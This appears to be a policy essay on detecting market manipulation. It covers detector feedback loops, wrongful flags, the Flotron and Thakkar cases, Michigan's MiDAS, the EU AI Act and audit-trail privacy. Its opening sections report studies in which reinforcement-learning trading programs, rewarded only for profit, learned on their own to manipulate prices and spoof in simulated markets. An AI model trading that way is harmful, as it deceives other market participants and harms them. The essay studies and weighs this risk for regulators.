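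*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, July 2026) describes a program that learned to manipulate prices through trades in a simulated market. In that market, a series of small purchases raises the price more than one large sale lowers it, so a trader can end with no shares and a profit. The program had 500 practice rounds and was not told how prices respond to trades. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step. At intermediate volatility, it beat a conventional method that knew the correct form of the price model but had to estimate its parameters from data.

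At the highest of the three volatility levels, neither the program nor a strategy calculated with perfect knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit. The researchers had based that level on real trading in Microsoft shares, and the intermediate level was less than a fifth as high. The program bought first because of how they wrote its reward, and changing a sign made it sell first. The study is therefore good evidence that a program can find a weakness without a model of the market, but weaker evidence that such weaknesses are profitable in ordinary share trading.

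*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, reviews this kind of research and concludes that spoofing by trading agents is common and disrupts markets. The programs learned to spoof in simulations, so the finding does not show how many programs manipulate real exchanges.

### What this means for laws about intent

Coscia's request for a decoy was evidence of his intent, but a program that learns to trade may spoof without being asked to. Its developer can tell it to make a profit, let it place ordinary orders and honestly say that nobody intended to deceive. Byrd thinks the CFTC's guidance, which excludes reckless conduct from spoofing, may leave a program's inadvertent spoofing outside the US ban.

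In García Arenas's model, the program sometimes does better if its misleading order trades, because it can then resell the shares quickly. Such an order distorts the order book like any spoof order, but it is hard to say that the trader intends to cancel it.

The EU's test fits learning programs better because it starts with whether an order gives a false signal. EU rules also require firms to test their algorithms so that they don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A regulator can enforce that duty without proving intent.

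A firm may also form intent after its program starts trading. If the firm's own system gives the program high spoofing scores for a month and the firm leaves it running, it becomes harder to call the spoofing accidental. Investigators would then want the program's reward formula, the list of actions it could take and its scores during training. A firm could also test its program before using it. García Arenas derives an upper limit on the penalties at which the program in the model can learn to manipulate, and a firm could set its penalty above that limit.

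### How a detector stops noticing

Nobody has to adapt for a detector to deteriorate. It can do so by learning from its own alerts.

Suppose a market has two kinds of manipulation, A and B, with 100 episodes of each a year. For each kind, there are also 100 innocent episodes that look similar. A firm's old system was good at finding A, so its records label all 100 A episodes as manipulation but only 20 of the B episodes. A new model scores each episode by the share of similar past episodes labeled as manipulation, which is 100 / 200, or 0.5, for A and 20 / 200, or 0.1, for B. The firm raises an alert at 0.2, so the model misses B.

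Over the next year, analysts review every A-like episode and confirm 100 cases. No B-like episode triggers an alert, so the firm records all 200 as innocent. After retraining on both years, the score for B falls to 20 / 400, or 0.05, and a year later it is 0.03. The detector misses half of all manipulation, but its measured recall on the latest year's labels is 100% because the missed cases are labeled innocent.

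Now suppose manipulators notice which method gets them caught, and 60 of the A episodes become B episodes. Analysts confirm 40 cases instead of 100. True recall has fallen to 20%, but the firm's records show a 60% drop in manipulation and no missed cases.

A random audit can break the loop, but only if the firm leaves unchecked episodes out of the training data. Suppose that, before anyone switches, analysts check 20 of the 200 B-like episodes and find manipulation in ten. If the firm still records the other 180 as innocent, the share of that year's B-like episodes labeled as manipulation is 10 / 200, or 0.05, and B still triggers no alerts. If it leaves those 180 out, the share is 10 / 20, or 0.5, and the model will start to flag B-like episodes.

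### Defences and their costs

Scheduled retraining deals with drift and shortens the time an adapted manipulator goes unnoticed. Each new version of the detector needs testing, and a model trained only on recent data may stop recognising older methods, which manipulators can return to. Wang and Wellman's detector kept catching every earlier version of the manipulator because its training data included all of them. A firm can do the same with its old cases, and compare each new model with the current one on a fixed set of those cases before switching. FINRA's analysts choose the training examples by hand, which is slower but gives them a chance to notice a bad label.

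Combining detectors makes it harder for manipulators to avoid all of them, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 70% and raise 2,000 false alarms a month. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91% of the manipulation and raise nearly 4,000 false alarms. Models trained on the same labels tend to miss the same things, so the real gain is smaller. Adding a written rule helps because it doesn't depend on those labels.

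The experiments best support detectors that measure harm instead of looking for one known pattern. In both the laboratory and Wang and Wellman's simulation, manipulation that was harder to notice also moved prices less. If a detector looks for price distortion, a manipulator therefore has to choose between being noticed and earning little. Fabre and Challet take this approach by calculating what a spoofer could gain from an order, and their network is simple enough to run in real time. However, honest large orders move prices too, so the firm still needs evidence about what the trader did next.

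Manipulation can also cause harm outside the market. On the last trading day of February 1999, fund managers at RT Capital, a Canadian investment company, pushed up the closing price of a stock they held. They lost about $1,200 on the trades but raised the reported value of their holding by $3.20 million, which increased the fees their clients paid. A price check would show a small, brief jump. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suggest reducing the incentive to manipulate closing prices by basing contracts on the volume-weighted average price instead.

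Keeping thresholds confidential stops manipulators from trading just inside them. But thresholds are hard to keep secret for long, because staff change jobs, several firms may use the same supplier's default settings, and court judgments describe the evidence in detail, as the one in the Mizuho case did. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest traders to learn why their orders keep being questioned. A firm can reduce this problem by disclosing the conduct it looks for and keeping only the thresholds private.

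Random audits of unflagged activity can find methods that no detector covers, and manipulators can't plan around them. But checking 1,000 unflagged account-days at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours of analysts' time, about half as long as reviewing all of the broker's monthly alerts. The broker can get more from those hours by dividing them, for example by checking 500 of the 5,000 account-days with the sharpest price reversals and 500 of the other 985,000. Each case found in the smaller group then represents ten, and each one in the larger group represents 1,970. Even if the audit finds nothing in the larger group, 0.6% of those account-days, or about 5,900, could plausibly be manipulative.

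To check its labels, a firm should recheck closed alerts, record where each label came from, and keep a list of cases that it learned of without the detector, such as through a customer's complaint or a question from an exchange. It should never use these cases for training. If the detector had flagged eight of 20 such cases, its recall on them would be 40%, with a plausible range from 22% to 61%. This estimate is rough, and complaints are more likely to involve conspicuous manipulation, but the detector had no part in choosing the cases.

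## Limiting the harm to people and firms wrongly flagged

A firm that rechecks its closed alerts may find manipulators it let go, but it is less likely to find the innocent people it reported, because most of them never learn they were suspected and so never complain.

### What a false alarm can lead to

Most false alarms end when an analyst closes them. If the analyst wrongly believes the alert, the next step is usually a confidential report, which goes to the market regulator in the EU and the UK. US brokers send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that received about 4.6 million of them from financial firms of all kinds in fiscal year 2023. Federal law forbids the broker to tell the customer about the report and protects the broker from lawsuits over it.

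There is good reason to keep a flag secret, since a warned suspect could delete messages or move money. But secrecy also stops an innocent customer from correcting a misunderstanding that one email might have cleared up. Suppose a pension fund cancels far more orders than its peers because it has just hired a manager who trades differently. The fund could prove this in minutes if asked.

Secrecy also makes the mistakes hard to count. The FCA's total of 3,806 reports for 2025 doesn't show how many described lawful trading. Even the FCA could only estimate that number from its own files, because a report that led to no action may concern an innocent trader or a guilty one whom nobody had time to pursue.

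Firms also have a reason to report when in doubt, because reporting an innocent customer in good faith carries no fine comparable to those for failing to report. In 2018 the FCA fined the broker Interactive Brokers (UK) about £1 million for poor surveillance and for failing to report suspicious trades.

Under UK law, a bank that suspects a payment involves money laundering must ask the authorities for consent to make it and wait up to seven working days for an answer. If they refuse, the bank must wait another 31 days, which a court can extend by up to 186 days. The bank often can't explain the delay to the customer without risking an offence. Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, sued HSBC for more than $300 million over losses he blamed on such delays. In 2012 the High Court ruled for the bank because its staff had genuinely suspected money laundering, and the bank did not have to show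 that they were right. A broker's customers can face the same delay when they try to withdraw money.

### The acquittal of Andre Flotron

A few suspicions end in court. US police arrested Andre Flotron, a Swiss former precious metals trader at UBS, in 2017 while he was visiting New Jersey. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-UBS Metals Trader Flotron Beats Spoofing Conspiracy Case* (2018), he faced up to 25 years in prison. The judge threw out six charges because prosecutors had brought them in Connecticut instead of Chicago, where the trades took place. That left one count of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud.

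Data analysis was central to the trial. Prosecutors showed the jury several hundred episodes in which Flotron's orders allegedly fitted the usual spoofing pattern. One prosecutor told the jury that "the pattern speaks for itself", according to *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (Histed, Martinez and Bond, 2018). Prosecutors also called two former colleagues, who testified in exchange for not being prosecuted. One said he had learned to spoof by watching Flotron.

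Flotron's lawyer called this "prosecution by statistics" and said the government had picked a few hundred trades from hundreds of thousands. The objection is serious. If an honest trader makes 300,000 trades and one in a thousand happens to fit the pattern, an analyst can show a jury 300 convincing charts. To judge whether the pattern is habitual or due to chance, the jury needs to know how often it appears in all of the trader's activity and in other people's. The FCA gave the tribunal that kind of comparison in the Mizuho case.

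The defence's expert testified that one of the cooperating traders cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate and that Flotron's large orders traded much more often. The prosecution replied that the other trading was irrelevant: "Those are the days you walk into a bank and don't rob it." The jury acquitted Flotron after about five hours. The defence had paid the expert about $1 million, which few people accused of spoofing could afford.

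The verdict doesn't establish that Flotron never spoofed, because the government had to prove an agreement to commit fraud. In February 2019 he accepted a civil order that imposed a $100,000 penalty and a one-year trading ban (CFTC, 2019). He neither admitted nor denied liability, and the order barred him from denying it in public (Zwirb, *U.S. District Court Orders Former Precious Metals Trader to Pay Penalty*). Nothing in the published accounts of the trial suggests that a machine learning model picked him out; people chose the episodes and drew the charts.

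### The case against Jitesh Thakkar

Jitesh Thakkar's software company near Chicago, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to spoof futures on the S&P 500 share index. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and spoofing in January 2018, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), a law firm's note, reports that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because the government had no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury split 10–2 in Thakkar's favour on the spoofing charges, and prosecutors dropped them in April 2019. The CFTC's civil case continued until August 2020, when the agency agreed to dismiss its charges against Thakkar and his company accepted an order to pay $72,600, according to Rosen's *CFTC agrees to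 dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (2020). Thakkar had faced accusations for two years and seven months, from the first complaint to that settlement.

Thakkar's case was one of six that the Justice Department announced together, against eight people. John Cronan, who then led its Criminal Division, credited data analysis, traditional police work and help from companies. Order data could show how Sarao traded, but a better detector would not have settled the dispute about Thakkar, which was over what he knew as the programmer. According to Perkins Coie, his defence was that he had never met Sarao in person, that Sarao had said only that he wanted his orders to stay at the back of the queue, and that the company earned $24,000 for the software and no share of the trading profits.

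### When the flag itself was wrong

Public cases in which a trade surveillance alert by itself led to a wrongful freeze or charge are very hard to find. The secrecy of the reports would hide many such cases, so the scarcity of public examples is weak evidence that they don't happen. The best-documented failures of this kind occurred in public benefits systems and involved simple computer programs.

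Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over the quarter, so someone who earned $6,000 in the first half and then lost their job would appear to have been working while claiming benefits. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

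The state later reviewed the accusations, and Robert Charette reported the results in IEEE Spectrum in 2018:

| How the state decided | Cases | Wrong | Approximate number of wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

Many people missed the chance to object because the system sent its questions to online accounts they no longer checked. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

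Bank of America made a similar mistake with the debit cards it issued for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. In 2020 it began to freeze accounts automatically when they matched a simple set of fraud flags. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US consumer finance regulator, found in 2022 that the bank had replaced proper investigations with this filter and given honest customers little recourse. The bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank $225 million in total.

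Both systems caused damage because their flags were treated as decisions. Avoiding machine learning would not have prevented either failure, since both systems applied written rules.

### Costs to the market

False alarms can also make trading more expensive for people who are never accused. If a regulator keeps questioning a market maker about routine order cancellations, the firm may offer fewer shares or quote wider spreads.

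I know of no study that measures how surveillance alerts affect market makers, but two experiments with fees offer indirect evidence. In April 2012, Canadian regulators began to charge traders for each message they sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2013), found that messages fell by about 30% and spreads widened by about 9%. The same month, the Italian exchange introduced a penalty for placing too many orders per trade. Friederich and Payne, in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (2015), found that the number of shares on offer fell sharply and trades moved prices more. These results are evidence against judging traders by their cancellations alone. They are less relevant to alerts that also look for a trade on the opposite side, because a fee affects every cancellation and a well-designed alert flags only a few.

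Missed manipulation also harms traders. JPMorgan's 2020 settlement over years of spoofing included about $312 million in restitution for traders on the other side. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found in the laboratory that the possibility of manipulation widens spreads, so honest investors pay more to trade even when nobody is manipulating the market.

Ordinary investors pay wider spreads if market makers retreat from overzealous surveillance or expect to be cheated. Comparing each trader with its own kind of firm, as in the earlier example of the market maker and the pension fund, reduces the cost of overzealous surveillance with little loss of detection. Raising every threshold would also reduce that cost, but it would let more manipulators through.

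### Does the EU AI Act treat trade surveillance as high-risk?

The AI Act imposes its main duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Commentators disagree about whether systems that detect financial crime belong in this class. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" (copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). This wording doesn't support the claim by Pyralink, a compliance vendor, that fraud detection systems "fall squarely" into the high-risk class.

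Trade surveillance doesn't really need that exception, because Annex III is an exhaustive list and doesn't include market surveillance by a broker or exchange. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also state that buying shares and other securities is not an essential service under the credit-scoring entry. But the same software can be classed as high-risk if somebody uses it for another purpose.

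One such purpose is managing staff. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The draft excludes systems that an employer uses only to meet legal duties, such as logging transactions under market abuse rules. If a bank also used its traders' alert counts to set bonuses, the exclusion would no longer apply.

Annex III also covers systems that police or prosecutors use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. In the draft's example, software that searches transactions for signs of money laundering falls outside the high-risk class, but it may fall inside if it adds personal data and assesses individuals. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor's program that finds layering in anonymous orders would probably be outside the class, and one that scores named traders by their relatives and phone records would probably be inside.

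It is harder to tell whether market regulators fall within the class, because many of them punish manipulation with administrative fines. The draft excludes administrative offences, but it also notes that a country's own label doesn't determine whether an offence is criminal, since courts look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. In the *Garlsson Real Estate* case in 2018, the EU's Court of Justice found that an Italian administrative fine for market manipulation could count as criminal. A regulator that profiles individuals before imposing heavy fines therefore can't be sure that it is outside the class.

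According to the European Commission, having a person approve a system's output does not by itself take the system out of the high-risk class. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of this year.

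The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Ordinary trade surveillance is not listed there, so a customer whose broker acts on a surveillance alert would not have that right. EU data protection law gives individuals some protection against significant decisions made by software alone, with exceptions where the law authorises such decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A supplier's score might therefore count as a decision if a broker froze accounts whenever the score passed a threshold.

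### Who answers when a system fails

Regulators generally hold a firm responsible for its surveillance system, whoever built it. EU rules, which the UK kept, let a firm pay a supplier to analyse its data and produce alerts, but the firm remains fully responsible and must keep enough expertise to judge the supplier's work. When the FCA fined the UK arm of Interactive Brokers, which had left surveillance of its trades to a team at its US affiliate, it faulted the firm for having too little input into the design of the surveillance reports and for failing to test them.

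FINRA's supervision rule also applies to brokers that use outside software. FINRA reminded brokers in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI tools whether they build or buy them. The largest banks have additional duties for their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out principles for US banks that included independent testing, regular monitoring and checks on models bought from suppliers. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles to large UK banks since May 2024.

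These duties mostly protect the market and the firm. A customer whose account a broker wrongly freezes can sue the broker, subject to the contract and any legal protection for reporting suspicions, but usually has no contract with the software supplier. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under these rules for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a trader who loses only profit cannot. A broker may be able to recover some of its costs from the supplier if their contract allows it.

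### Privacy and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Catching manipulators who trade through several brokers requires records on millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The largest dispute over such records concerns the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders across US trading venues and logged 154 trillion events in 2024.

The original plan called for customers' personal details. The SEC has removed them in stages, as its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains:

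- In 2020 it allowed the exchanges and FINRA to stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers for individuals.
- In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of people in the US.
- In January 2026 it made those changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let the operators delete the details already collected.

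Only a code remains for each customer, and it lets a regulator follow one person's trading across brokers without seeing a name. If the trading looks suspicious, the regulator can ask brokers for the customer's identity through an older system. This protects people whom nobody suspects and means an analyst first judges the trading without knowing whose it is.

Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected in 2025 that the agency was "wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime" and argued that regulators would find it harder to understand suspicious activity, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Some abuse does become harder to detect, such as manipulation through a spouse's account. The couple's accounts have different codes, and a shared address would have made them easy to link. Without addresses,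 software has to link them by similarities in their trading.

After a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data, a securities industry trade group urged the agency to go further and end the customer codes as well, because they tie each investor to a permanent trading history, InvestmentNews reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*. The concern is reasonable, because anyone who learned from another source that a person had bought an unusual set of shares on particular days could probably find that person's code. But without any code, a trader who buys at one broker and sells at another would look like two different people. The SEC opened a full review of the audit trail in April 2026, including questions about privacy and civil liberties, and took comments until 22 June.

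### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**A human decision before any sanction.** EU rules already require human analysis of possible market abuse. In Michigan, the error rate was 44% with some human involvement and 85% without, which suggests that human review helps. The state didn't assign cases to people at random, so easier cases may account for part of the gap. The 44% error rate also suggests that reviewers can end up doing little more than approving alerts. A reviewer needs the authority to reject an alert and has to record the evidence for each decision.

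A trader accused on the basis of a model should be able to see its version, inputs, threshold and known errors. EU rules require firms to keep their analysis of suspicious trading for five years, including their reasons for reporting it or not. A fair defence also needs the system's own history, as the British Post Office scandal shows. More than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, and defendants struggled to get the records of its known faults. Disclosing a threshold to a defendant could help manipulators, so a court may need to restrict who sees it.

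People can appeal only if they know that a decision has been made against them, and in Michigan many didn't know. A customer can't appeal against a secret report, but a broker can tell the customer that it has frozen the account and ask for documents without revealing whether it has sent a report. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal. Counting successful appeals underestimates the errors, because some innocent people give up or move to another broker.

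**Error audits.** Brokers should recheck a random sample of freezes to estimate how many were wrong, because complaint counts can't replace this check. If a broker rechecks 200 of the year's freezes at random and finds that 30 were wrong, the true error rate is probably between 11% and 21%. The broker should also calculate the rate separately for groups such as market makers, new customers and customers abroad, since a low average can hide a high rate in one of them. Only the regulator can audit confidential reports, by investigating a random sample thoroughly enough to tell innocent traders from unproven cases. I have found no published audit of this kind, a gap that regulators could fill fairly cheaply.

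**Limits on automatic freezes.** A broker can also apply the earlier alert rule to freezes, acting when the chance of abuse is above 1 / (1 + *R*), where *R* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrong freeze. Suppose leaving a stolen account open would cost its owner $10,000. If a wrong freeze lasts a week and costs an innocent customer $5,000, *R* is 2 and the chance of theft must be above 33% to justify a freeze. If it lasts an hour and costs $50, *R* is 200 and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. An automatic freeze is therefore easy to justify for the hour it takes to phone the customer, but much harder to justify for a week.

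FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a broker hold a transaction or withdrawal when it reasonably believes that somebody is exploiting an older or vulnerable customer. The broker must begin a review immediately and normally tell the people authorised on the account within two business days. The hold expires after 15 business days unless the review supports an extension. A rule for suspected manipulation could set the same deadlines but waive the notice requirement when a regulator asks.
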